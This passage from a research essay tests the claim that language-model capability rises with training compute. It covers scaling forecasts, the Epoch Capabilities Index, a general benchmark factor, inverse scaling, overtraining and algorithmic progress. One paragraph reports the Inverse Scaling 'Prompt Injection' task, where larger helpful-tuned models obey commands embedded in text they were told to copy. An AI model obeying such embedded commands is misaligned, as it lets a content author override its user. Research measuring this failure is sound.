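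There is also a theoretical reason to expect some real thresholds. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies a retrieval problem that a transformer cannot solve at a given difficulty unless it has a minimum number of layers, and changing how performance is measured would not remove that requirement. It is hard to say how many everyday tasks have a similar requirement, especially since a chain of thought lets a model spread its work over many tokens.

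Averages can hide a jump as well as create one. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), reports that the remaining discontinuities include cases where training runs with different random seeds split into two groups, one that acquires the ability and one that does not. The average over many runs can then rise gradually even though individual runs jump. Averages can also hide changes within a test, because scores on questions of different difficulty can move in opposite directions and cancel out, leaving the overall score flat.

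Later work has settled that many of the original jumps depended on the measure, and that an exact-match chart alone is not enough to infer a sudden change inside a model. It has not shown that every jump depends on the measure. As recently as October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes whether emergence is sudden as contested. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends that anyone claiming an emergent ability first use a continuous score, separate easy questions from hard ones, vary the prompts, remove the worked examples and look for internal changes that precede the jump. According to Berti and colleagues, Wei and colleagues catalogued 137 emergent abilities, and researchers have not yet tested most of them for an internal mechanism.

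Exact match is often the right measure for users. If one digit of a ten-digit account number is wrong, a bank transfer goes to the wrong account. Counting correct digits may show in advance that the next model will succeed, but users still see an abrupt change from a useless model to a useful one.

### How accurate the forecasts are

Since 2025, several groups have tested the forecasts, with results that seem to conflict. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) took 46 tasks from an existing collection of training runs and looked for the simplest useful pattern, in which accuracy is a straight-line function of the exponentiated loss. They found a close fit on 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores were very noisy, showed no trend, rose suddenly, or got worse with scale.

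The pattern could also depend on details outside the model, such as the text used to measure loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama, using HellaSwag, a test of common sense. When they measured loss on C4, both groups' scores followed the same curve. When they measured it on computer code, the models trained on C4 seemed much better at a given loss. On CoQA, a question-answering test, switching from C4 to code for measuring loss reversed which training text looked better.

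Changing the experimental set-up had similar effects. Two research teams had ten tasks in common, and Lourie and colleagues show three on which their trends differed. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one team's runs but followed a regular trend in the other's, where the test had a different number of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one team's runs because the models' losses spanned too narrow a range. So the irregularity came partly from the tasks and partly from how researchers had tested models on them.

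Krajewski and colleagues got much better results by controlling nearly everything. They trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters, using the same architecture, training recipe and mixture of web text, code and maths. For their main forecast, they kept to 20 tokens per parameter and fitted the direct formula to runs of between 3 × 10^18 and 6 × 10^21 FLOP. They then predicted scores on 12 benchmarks for models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute. The error averaged 2.0 percentage points, and ranged from half a point on the science questions of SciQ to 5.6 points on the school maths problems of GSM8K.

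In a separate comparison, the direct forecast had an average error of 1.5 points, against 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-step method, which predicts loss first. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the difference to the second step amplifying errors from the first, as in the example above. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, a two-step curve fitted the smaller models better than one of the direct curves but gave a worse forecast for the larger ones.

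These forecasts depended on which models were included in the fit and what data they were trained on. The researchers left out of the main fit any model that scored less than five points above chance, because such scores were too noisy. That is sensible, but those are the models one would have to use to predict an emergent ability. When the team trained another set of models with the same compute but only on C4, several general benchmarks still scaled smoothly, while scores on maths and code were no better than random.

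A low average error can also make a law look better than it is. If scores barely change from model to model, even a crude guess will be close. On MMLU, Hu and colleagues found that a logistic scaling law had an error of 3.6 points, while always predicting the average accuracy from their training data gave an error of 3.9. The law had therefore captured very little about how the models differed on this test.

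Hu and colleagues did better by dropping the fixed formula. They trained a small neural network on records from 144 pretraining runs of models with 90 million to one billion parameters. The network uses a model's accuracies and its probabilities for individual tokens during the first 20% of a new run to forecast its accuracy over the remaining 80%. On 66 tasks, the network's mean error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for logistic laws, even though the researchers gave the logistic laws the true later loss instead of a forecast of it.

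Most of the gain came from the record of past accuracies, since a version of the network without any information about loss achieved about 90% of the improvement. For these tasks, the start of the accuracy curve was therefore more useful than the exact value of the later average loss. The full network still performed well on models with up to 12 billion parameters and on a model that is not purely a transformer, whereas the logistic laws had about four times more error on those models than on runs that resembled their training data.

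The network also predicted which of two training configurations would end up better on a task, but it was right only 76.6% of the time. Logistic laws were right 63.7% of the time, and random guessing would get 50%. Many of the differences between configurations are presumably small, so a forecast can be accurate to within two points and still get the order wrong.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 5,000 existing and 2,000 new evaluations of released models with many kinds of post-training. They estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at a given amount of pretraining compute, rather than predicting each model's score. An S-curve fit this boundary well. At 10^24 FLOP, this boundary was 83% on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, and 54% on the hardest problems from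 MATH.

To see whether the boundary lasted, they fitted it to one period's models and checked it on the next period's. On four of the six tests, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. That tolerance would allow 4% of models to exceed the boundary, twice the intended share. Across all six tests, the average error was 2.2 points when the boundary depended on compute and 3.6 points when it was constant. Including compute therefore helped, but much of the apparent stability would have been there without it.

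In a second analysis, Zhang and colleagues estimated the best scores that models with 13 billion parameters could achieve at different dates. The estimate rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest MATH problems, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, which relies more on knowledge. Developers may have trained the later models on more text, so the comparison doesn't hold compute constant. Still, an old estimate of what a small model can do in maths could be far too low.

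### When a forecast is likely to hold

These results are compatible because the researchers asked different questions. In a controlled set of runs, compute is almost the only thing that changes, so it can account for most of the change in scores. Released models with the same compute may have had very different data and post-training. Zhang and colleagues could still find a regular upper boundary of scores, much as one could estimate the best marathon time for each age without being able to predict a particular runner's time. A laboratory that repeats its own recipe can forecast better than an outsider who knows only a model's training compute.

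Averages are easier to predict than single tasks. If models jump from 0% to 100% on each of ten tasks, and the jumps come at evenly spaced levels of compute, the average score climbs steadily by ten points at a time. Similarly, OpenAI found with GPT-4 that the overall pass rate on programming problems was smooth, even though performance on some individual problems went down as models grew. The 39% found by Lourie and colleagues is the share of single tasks with a particular kind of curve, and a combined score could be predictable even if most of the tasks in it were not.

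How far a forecast reaches beyond the fitted models also matters. Zhang and colleagues checked their boundary only within the range of compute that both periods covered, and Hu and colleagues observed the first fifth of every run they forecast. Krajewski and colleagues did extrapolate, by a factor of up to 6.7. Extrapolation is not always safe, because scores on Word in Context went from chance to above chance within a factor of about eight.

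Extrapolating from one family of models to another adds further risk. In *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025) fitted a formula that predicts task performance directly, using training compute and prompt length. Their 12 models were all versions of two Llama 2 models, so the fit covered essentially two levels of compute. When they tested the formula on five other models across three kinds of task, 11 of the 15 errors were below six points. On common-sense questions, however, the forecast for one small Gemma model was 26 points too low, although that model's training compute was not far outside the fitted range.

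Performance on tasks therefore rises predictably in a fairly restricted sense. If the data and training recipe stay fixed and existing models already score above chance, a developer can often predict the score of a model several times larger to within a few points. If every existing model scores at chance, no comparable method works reliably, and the developer can't tell from lower loss alone when the score will start to rise. Barak's claim concerns only the order of models, so it doesn't depend on such forecasts. But anyone who wants to use it to predict what the next model will be able to do needs accurate forecasts of task scores, which are available only for some tasks.

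## Whether capability can be put on one scale

We can forecast performance on one test from that test's scores alone, but Barak's claim is about intelligence in general. To say that intelligence never falls as compute grows, we have to be able to rank any two models, and their test scores don't always let us do that.

Suppose model A scores 80% on a maths test and 50% on a coding test, while model B scores 60% and 75%. If both tests count equally, B is ahead by 67.5 to 65. If maths counts for 60% of the total, A is ahead by 68 to 66. Which model counts as more intelligent therefore depends on the weights. If B had been trained with ten times as much compute as A, the comparison would fit Barak's claim with equal weights but contradict it with the heavier weight on maths. A third model that scored 85% on both tests would be ahead of A and B whatever the weights, so the problem arises only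 when each model beats the other on at least one test.

### Building an index

Another problem with a simple average is that most models have not been tested on most benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) compares models across several years using 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. To handle the missing scores, it uses a method similar to one from educational testing that lets examiners compare students who sat different exams.

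Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a single number for its capability, C, and gives each test a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. The slope is how sharply the expected score rises around that point. The formula is the same kind of S-curve that developers use to convert loss into accuracy, with capability in place of loss. Epoch fits the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together so that the formula matches the observed scores as closely as possible. The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so if the index rises with compute, that pattern comes from the scores rather than from how Epoch built the index.

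Two of the tests, WeirdML (machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles), have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty. On WeirdML, the slope times this gap, α(C − D), is 0.08 × 4.6 = 0.37, which gives an expected score of 59%. On ARC-AGI it is 0.97, which gives an expected score of 72%. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI.

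We can also use the formula in reverse, estimating capability from a score, to compare models that have no test in common. For example, we would estimate a capability of 150 for a model known only to score 59% on WeirdML, and 140 for one known only to score 25% on ARC-AGI. In practice, Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, and it publishes an uncertainty range with each estimate.

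The units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* notes that the scale has no maximum and that ECI points don't correspond to a fixed gain in accuracy. Stretching the top half of the scale, and bending the S-curves to match, would leave the models in the same order. That order is enough for Barak's claim, but it doesn't show that going from 140 to 150 is as big an improvement as going from 130 to 140 unless one also accepts that the logistic curve is the right shape for every test.

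The weighting problem also remains, because whoever chooses the tests influences their weights. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty would in effect double its weight, even if the questions stayed the same. The current index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and a different 41 could put A ahead of B.

### The general factor

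One number per model is informative only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, and they mostly do. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means that both benchmarks rank the models in the same order. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same field and 0.68 for pairs from different fields, so a model's rank in coding is quite a good guide to its rank in maths.

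Researchers usually summarise such correlations with principal component analysis. The first principal component is the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. The second captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. If there are *n* tests, each rescaled to have the same variance, and every pair has correlation *r*, the first component accounts for

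(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

of the total variance. Twelve unrelated tests would give 8%, and twelve tests that all correlate at 0.73 would give 75%. A large first component is therefore another way of describing a high average correlation.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. The first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variance in scores, and the first three together explained about 97%. Within each family, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute (R² above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit), though families differed in how much capability they got from a given amount of compute. These results are good support for Barak's first premise, since they cover many tests at once and compare models within a family,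 as he does. But a typical family has only three to five models, and a straight line can easily fit so few points.

Ruan and colleagues also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent, using only models weaker than GPT-3.5 and ordinary tests that don't require a model to act as an agent. Programming ability mattered most. So at least some of what makes a model a good agent shows up in tests where it only answers questions.

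Later studies found a first factor of similar size. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor explained 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) put the first component at 79.4% for 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks. Both studies took their scores from the same public leaderboard, so they are not independent confirmations. Zhu's 96 configurations also include some models more than once, at different reasoning settings. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a more varied set of benchmarks, including vision and computer use, and its first component captured only about half the variance. In human test batteries, the first factor typically explains 40 to 60%, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

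Krakauer also reports that the factor weakened when reasoning models arrived. On four benchmarks, its share fell from 92% among models released between 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024. But the later group contained only four models, and Krakauer says the sample is too small to confirm a second factor. Zhu's much larger sample from July 2026, when reasoning models were common, still had one dominant factor.

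The second component varies much more between studies. For Ruan and colleagues, it emphasised maths and coding. In Krakauer's data, it separated school maths and short programming problems from competition maths and graduate-level science. In Epoch's, it picked out models that were good at agentic tasks but weak at vision and advanced maths. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which explains the "Claudiness" in Epoch's title. Epoch's second component was only borderline distinguishable from noise. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that one earlier study found three factors and another found one, and attributes such conflicts to the choice of models and tests.

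### Why a single factor appears

If maths and translation depended on entirely separate skills, but larger models learned more of both, the two scores would still be strongly correlated across models of many sizes. Principal component analysis would then find one dominant factor even though no single ability lay behind it. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in a large collection of open models is mainly a proxy for their size. Zhu reports that removing the fitted effect of size from each of Kearns's scores lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48.

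Developers rarely publish the size of their best models, so Zhu removed the effect of release date instead. Date accounted for about half the variation in the leading factor, and removing it lowered the factor's share of the tests' shared variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. The tests remain substantially correlated after either adjustment, so size and date explain only part of the correlation.

The factor follows model size, as Barak's first premise predicts, so the result is not a problem for his argument. But it does undermine the idea that compute increases one thing called intelligence, because separate skills that grow together would produce the same scores.

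Skills might also grow together because developers work on all of them at once. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, with a "contingent" world, in which each ability takes separate work and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both. Krakauer adds that models learn from overlapping collections of internet text and that laboratories optimise for well-known benchmarks.

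The Claudiness component is some evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced maths as a by-product. Epoch considers this evidence weak and thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence. But developers would also buy specialised data in a deep world if it were an efficient way to raise the underlying ability.

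How useful Barak's premise is depends on whether the world is deep or contingent. In a deep world, a developer who raises the index with more compute can expect improvement on tasks nobody has tested. In a contingent world, the index may rise just as reliably if the developer trains for what it measures, but performance on an untested task might not improve at all.

### What the index leaves out

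Ho and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks often lack realism and cover only a small part of economically useful work. Their own collection probably leans towards maths and reasoning. However, their capability scores also predict how well models handle longer tasks, which partly addresses the concern. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the human completion time of tasks the model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. The capability scores predicted the logarithm of this horizon with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for individual benchmarks. Some of that 0.85 must come from the wide range of model dates, because METR's measurements go back to models from 2019, and Epoch AI warns that models so far apart in time will rank similarly on almost any test.

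Zhu tested the objection more directly. Four of the 12 benchmarks were meant to represent paid or agentic work, including GDPval, a test built around professional tasks. After Zhu removed the effect of release date, these four did not form a factor of their own, as they should have if such work required a separate ability. Models that did well on the academic tests generally did well on these too.

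But one number was not quite enough. When Zhu hid each work-related test in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11, three factors gave slightly better predictions than one, reducing the squared error by about 4% of the variance in a typical score. Three factors had a similar advantage on the academic tests. They did better with the linear methods, which fitted best, but one factor did better with the tree-based methods. Zhu did not examine the models' effect on real businesses, so a high score on GDPval might still be a poor guide to how a model would handle a messy job over several months.

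The average fit also hides some large errors for particular models. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, Ho and colleagues found that their formula predicted too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. A specialised model can also have a low ECI but be excellent in its own field. Epoch publishes separate indices for software engineering and maths, and the software engineering index is a better guide than the general one for choosing a programming model.

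### Intelligence, usefulness and knowledge

In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"*, Barak acknowledges that there is no consensus definition of intelligence, but suggests that many people would accept two statements about it: more computational power or cognitive capacity leads to more intelligence, and whoever has more intelligence can have more impact on their environment. The first nearly restates his premise. The second is about what intelligence lets one do, which makes intelligence hard to separate from usefulness.

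Barak's distinction between capability and usefulness is still reasonable. A lower price or a faster reply makes a model more useful without changing which problems it can solve. If a base model adds questions to a maths worksheet instead of answering them, but a better prompt gets the right answers, the model already had the ability. Brief fine-tuning that makes it answer every time mainly makes it more useful. If no prompt works and the model needs long practice first, it is much harder to argue that the practice only made it more useful.

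Zhang and colleagues found that base models score close to the upper boundary for post-trained models with the same pretraining compute on the knowledge-heavy MMLU-Pro, but far below it on instruction following and the hardest MATH problems. Few people would count solving competition maths as usefulness, though it is natural to count instruction following that way.

Psychologists distinguish fluid intelligence from crystallised intelligence, which consists of acquired knowledge and skills. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes fluid intelligence as the capacity to solve novel problems independently of what one has learned. A model trained on more chemistry papers may answer more chemistry questions without being any better at a new kind of puzzle. According to Krakauer, the psychologists Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models,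 found a general factor that explained about 66% of the variance, and concluded that "achievement" was a better word for it than "intelligence". They thought the factor matched crystallised intelligence well and saw little evidence of fluid intelligence. Their 2024 study predates most reasoning models.

A general index combines knowledge and problem-solving, and the weight given to each affects how much credit each stage of training seems to deserve. Suppose a base model scores 50% on a knowledge test and 20% on a maths test, and after post-training it scores 55% and 80%. If knowledge makes up 90% of the index, the base model already has 82% of the finished model's score. If maths makes up 90%, it has 30%. The finished model scores higher under any weighting because it is ahead on both tests, but the share of its score already present after pretraining depends heavily on the weights.

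## Whether more training compute always means more capability

Barak's first premise applies within one paradigm, which he described as transformers trained according to best practice. That could cover models that differ only in scale, models that rival companies released in the same year, or models trained years apart. The premise does well when only scale differs. It does not hold for every pair of models from rival companies, and over several years raw training compute is a poor guide to capability unless one adjusts it for better methods.

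### The same recipe at a larger scale

If developers keep the training recipe fixed, more compute nearly always gives a better model overall. The recipe is everything about training except its scale: the architecture, the kind of text, the optimiser settings and the post-training. Loss falls along a smooth curve as compute grows, and Ruan and colleagues found that general capability rose with the logarithm of compute within each family of base models.

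Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months of 2024, covering an unusually wide range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Its methods had little time to improve between them. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, by the blogger tmychow, uses these models to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute. OpenAI's GPT-5 models also rank in the expected order on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which sets GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* gives GPT-5 mini 142.0 and GPT-5 nano 138.8, even though nano used a higher reasoning setting. OpenAI doesn't publish the training compute of any of the three, so their ranking is evidence that more compute brings more capability only if the models' names reflect how much compute each one used.

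### Tasks on which larger models did worse

More training compute makes models worse at some tasks. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, ran a public contest to find such tasks. They tested the entries on models trained with between 10^18 and 10^23 FLOP, including private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by exploiting the quirks of one model series. Eleven of the 99 submissions won prizes.

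In Memo Trap, a winner of the Inverse Scaling Prize, the model must complete a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ends in "heavy". Larger models are more likely to prefer "fonder" because they have learned the proverb better. In another winning task, the model must choose what a beagle is *not* a type of. Small models guess at random, while larger ones connect beagles with dogs but overlook the "not", and in many model series accuracy falls below chance at about 10^22 FLOP. In both tasks, the larger model misapplies something useful it has learned about text.

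The largest drop was on a logic task called Modus Tollens, where accuracy went from nearly 100% in small models to nearly 0% in large ones. The right answer to every question was "Yes", so a change in a model's general preference for "Yes" or "No" could produce the whole drop without any loss of reasoning ability.

Most of the declines did not continue with more training compute. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM, whose largest version had about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. Performance still fell steadily with scale on only four tasks. It fell and then rose on six, and rose throughout on one. The researchers suggest, though they did not test this directly, that medium-sized models have learned an easier task that resembles the real one, such as naming what a beagle is, while the largest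 can ignore it and do the real one.

Wei and colleagues also found that putting one solved example in the prompt stopped performance from falling steadily with size on all four remaining tasks. Adding written-out reasoning to the example made performance rise with size on four tasks, and PaLM became almost perfect at Modus Tollens at every size. But even when performance recovers at larger sizes, the largest model isn't always the best. With the original prompts, the largest PaLM still did worse than small ones on Memo Trap and the beagle-style questions. GPT-4 did worse on Memo Trap than every GPT-3 model.

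Strictly speaking, a U-shaped curve still contradicts the premise. If models trained with 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP score 60, 45 and 70, performance still fell between the first two. Some curves instead rise and then fall. In a task called Prompt Injection, the model should copy a sentence without obeying any command inside it. Performance improved up to about 10^21 FLOP, as models learned to copy, and then got worse as they began to follow the commands. McKenzie and colleagues noted that some of the worst results came from large models that developers had fine-tuned to be helpful. It would be odd to call these models less intelligent for following an instruction that smaller models couldn't follow, but they were worse at the task.

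We can't infer from the contest how common such tasks are, because the entrants were looking for them. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested 31 models on 1,485 problems from ordinary benchmarks. Models with at most 10 billion parameters did better than those with at least 70 billion on 115 problems (7.7%), by an average of 28 percentage points. The larger models did better on 715. The 28 points are probably an overestimate, because Hakim picked the 115 problems after seeing the scores. Even if size made no difference, small models would come out ahead on many problems by chance, and selecting only those problems would produce a large gap.

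In a more informative follow-up experiment, he gave the 115 problems to three small and four larger models, first with ordinary prompts and then with a request for a short answer. Asking for short answers raised the larger models' accuracy from 40% to 67% and lowered the small models' from 84% to 81%. The larger models overtook the small ones on school maths and science questions, but the gap barely changed on yes-or-no reading questions. So the larger models were able to solve many of these problems but got them wrong when they answered at length. However, Hakim compared models from several families, and by size rather than training compute.

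The truth of Barak's claim depends largely on whether intelligence means performance on each task or on tasks in general. More compute does not improve performance on every task, even with a fixed training recipe. But the declines are few compared with the gains, and changing the prompt often removes them, so they barely affect a measure of general performance.

### Longer pretraining and harder fine-tuning

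In a more awkward exception, longer pretraining keeps improving a model but leaves it worse after fine-tuning. For *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from different points in pretraining. They fine-tuned each version on the same instruction data, choosing the best learning rate for each.

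Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. But extending pretraining from 2.3 trillion to 3 trillion tokens, which took 30% more compute, made the fine-tuned model up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on science questions. It was no better than a version pretrained on half as much text.

This result matters in practice because developers deliberately train small models for a long time to make them cheap to use. By the end, OLMo-1B had about 3,000 tokens per parameter, or 150 times the ratio that minimises loss for a given amount of training compute, and Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter version had nearly 1,900. Springer and colleagues did not find the effect in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, so the effect may begin later in larger models.

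They trace the problem to models becoming more sensitive to changes in their parameters as pretraining goes on. When they added the same amount of random noise to the parameters of very small models, it did more damage to those pretrained for longer. Suppose a model's loss falls from 3.00 to 2.90 to 2.85 during pretraining, while the damage from fine-tuning grows from 0.10 to 0.15 to 0.25. The loss after fine-tuning is then 3.10, 3.05 and 3.10, so the last stretch of pretraining improves the base model but makes the fine-tuned model worse.

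The extra text may not be the cause. Developers usually lower the learning rate as pretraining goes on, so later versions of a model have been trained at lower rates as well as on more text. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, looked at two models whose developers had kept the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowered it only near the end. Sensitivity stayed flat while the rate was constant and rose steeply when the rate fell. They also fine-tuned one of the models, the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3, and found that the damage from fine-tuning jumped at the same point. They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

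It also doesn't fully account for the earlier results. Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero at the end of every run in their experiments on very small models, and the longer runs still produced more sensitive models. The two findings might be compatible, because longer runs of that kind also take more steps at a low learning rate, but nobody has yet separated the effect of longer training from the effect of those extra steps at the scale of a leading model.

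If the learning rate is largely responsible, developers can avoid much of the problem without using less compute. Rofin and colleagues found that gentler fine-tuning did less damage. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) kept the learning rate constant to the end of pretraining. Their 8-billion-parameter model had a loss 0.127 higher than the best model trained with the usual decay, and it scored 0.8 points lower on the tests they gave to base models. After fine-tuning, it scored 1.1 points higher. The 1-billion-parameter model showed the same reversal, but its advantage after fine-tuning was only 0.3 points.

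These gains are small, but they make "best practice" harder to define. With the same model size and data, one learning-rate schedule was best for the base model and another for the finished one. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) similarly reports that, among nine pretrained models each fine-tuned on six reasoning datasets, the best base model did not always give the best final result. A developer who chooses a recipe by its pretraining loss may therefore not get the best finished model.

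The claim that more training compute always means more capability should be tested on compute that developers actually use, because any exception could be avoided by leaving the extra compute unused. Tested this way, the claim is sometimes false for small models with very long pretraining, where more training can lower performance by two or three percent. Overtraining still doesn't lower the best result a developer can get from a given budget, since the developer can always stop at 2.3 trillion tokens.

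### Different recipes in the same year

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 was probably the first numbered GPT to use less training compute than its predecessor. The exact figures are uncertain because OpenAI has not published them. Each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, puts the compute needed to continue that pattern at 10^27 FLOP.

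GPT-5 was nevertheless the better model on many useful tasks, including coding and search. According to Epoch AI, this was because OpenAI had switched to a new kind of post-training, which teaches a model to reason, and applied it to a smaller base model. Epoch estimates that these methods can cut the pretraining compute needed for a given performance by about ten times, though it says the figure is rough and depends on the benchmark. In its illustration, $20 million of pretraining followed by $2 million of the new post-training matches $200 million of pretraining followed by $2 million of the old kind.

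GPT-4.5 gained about as much as one would expect from more pretraining. Using the trend from the Llama 3 models, tmychow predicted how much GPT-4.5 should improve on GPT-4 with ten times the pretraining compute, and found that it did at least that well. But other training recipes gained more from less pretraining, and GPT-4.5 may have disappointed OpenAI. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

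The models trained with the most compute were not reliably the best either. Epoch AI notes that Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly outperform competing labs' best models. Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train and expects that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less. If cost is a fair guide to compute, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 both used less than Grok 4, yet Epoch describes GPT-5 as state of the art when it was released a month after Grok 4.

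A model trained with more compute is not always more capable. The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that compute sets how capable a model can be with good post-training. Zhang and colleagues compared the two claims and found that base models with more training compute often scored lower than other developers' base models with less. But the score that only the top 2% of post-trained models exceeded rose much more consistently with compute.

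That result calls for caution because the curve they fitted to the boundary could not fall. They also tried a version that could, with a separate level for each range of compute. It predicted the next period's boundary slightly less well than the rising curve, so the restriction doesn't seem to have hidden a real decline. Their results also bear on whether compute raises one ability or many. They reduced the test scores to three components, which together explained about 95% of the variation, and only the first rose clearly with pretraining compute.

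The same test is difficult to run on the newest closed models. According to a comment under Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, compute figures are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones. Without those figures, an outsider can rank the models by capability but can't check whether ranking them by training compute gives the same order.

### How much less compute later models need

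Over several years, models have often become more capable without a large increase in training compute. Epoch AI reported in September 2025 that most of the leading models released in the two and a half years since GPT-4 had used less than three times its training compute. Yet the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before, according to its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning.

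Researchers call the improvement in methods algorithmic progress and usually express it as a multiplier on compute. If methods improve by a factor of 3 a year, a model trained today with 10^24 FLOP should match one trained two years ago with 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The factor of 3 comes from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues. In December 2025, Epoch AI put the yearly factor at about 6, with a range of 1 to 50. The same month, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated a factor of 16 to 60 for reaching a capability level that an earlier model had reached.

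Over two years, these become factors of 9, 36 and between 256 and 3,600. Epoch's range alone runs from no progress to a factor of 2,500. Suppose a 2024 model used 10^25 FLOP and a 2026 model used 10^24. With a factor of 3 a year, the older model should still be slightly ahead, but with a factor of 6, the newer one should be well ahead. Which model should be better therefore depends on the estimate used, although Barak's premise is supposed to settle that question.

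Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Catching up is easier than leading, because followers know that the goal is achievable and can copy the methods that worked. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes that frontier capabilities are likely to become widely available in less than a year, through open models that run on a personal computer. But the speed of catching up does not measure how much more efficiently the leading laboratory could reach a level that nobody has reached before.

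Zhang and colleagues also found that better methods don't help equally on every task and at every scale, so a single multiplier cannot describe all the gains. The boundary for hard maths problems moved up noticeably from one period to the next, while the boundary for knowledge-heavy questions stayed almost still. There may still have been some progress on knowledge, since most of the periods lasted only three months and even a factor of 3 a year amounts to just 1.3 over three months, but maths moved more in the same time. When they tested newly released models, the maths boundary had risen mainly for those trained with the most compute and hardly at all for those trained with less. A multiplier measured on small models would have missed most of that improvement.

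Much of what researchers count as better algorithms may really be better data, as Beren Millidge argued in 2025. Data can matter more than compute on some tasks. For example, the models that Krajewski and colleagues trained only on C4 were no better than random at maths and code. A FLOP count doesn't reflect differences in training text, so FLOP can only serve as Barak's "local unit" between models with similar data.

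### Learning from a stronger model

Some of the better data comes from other models. In distillation, a developer trains a student model to imitate the outputs of a stronger teacher model. The student gets worked answers that it could not have produced itself, and it may become much better than its own training compute would suggest. Only the student's developer saves compute, because someone had to train the teacher first.

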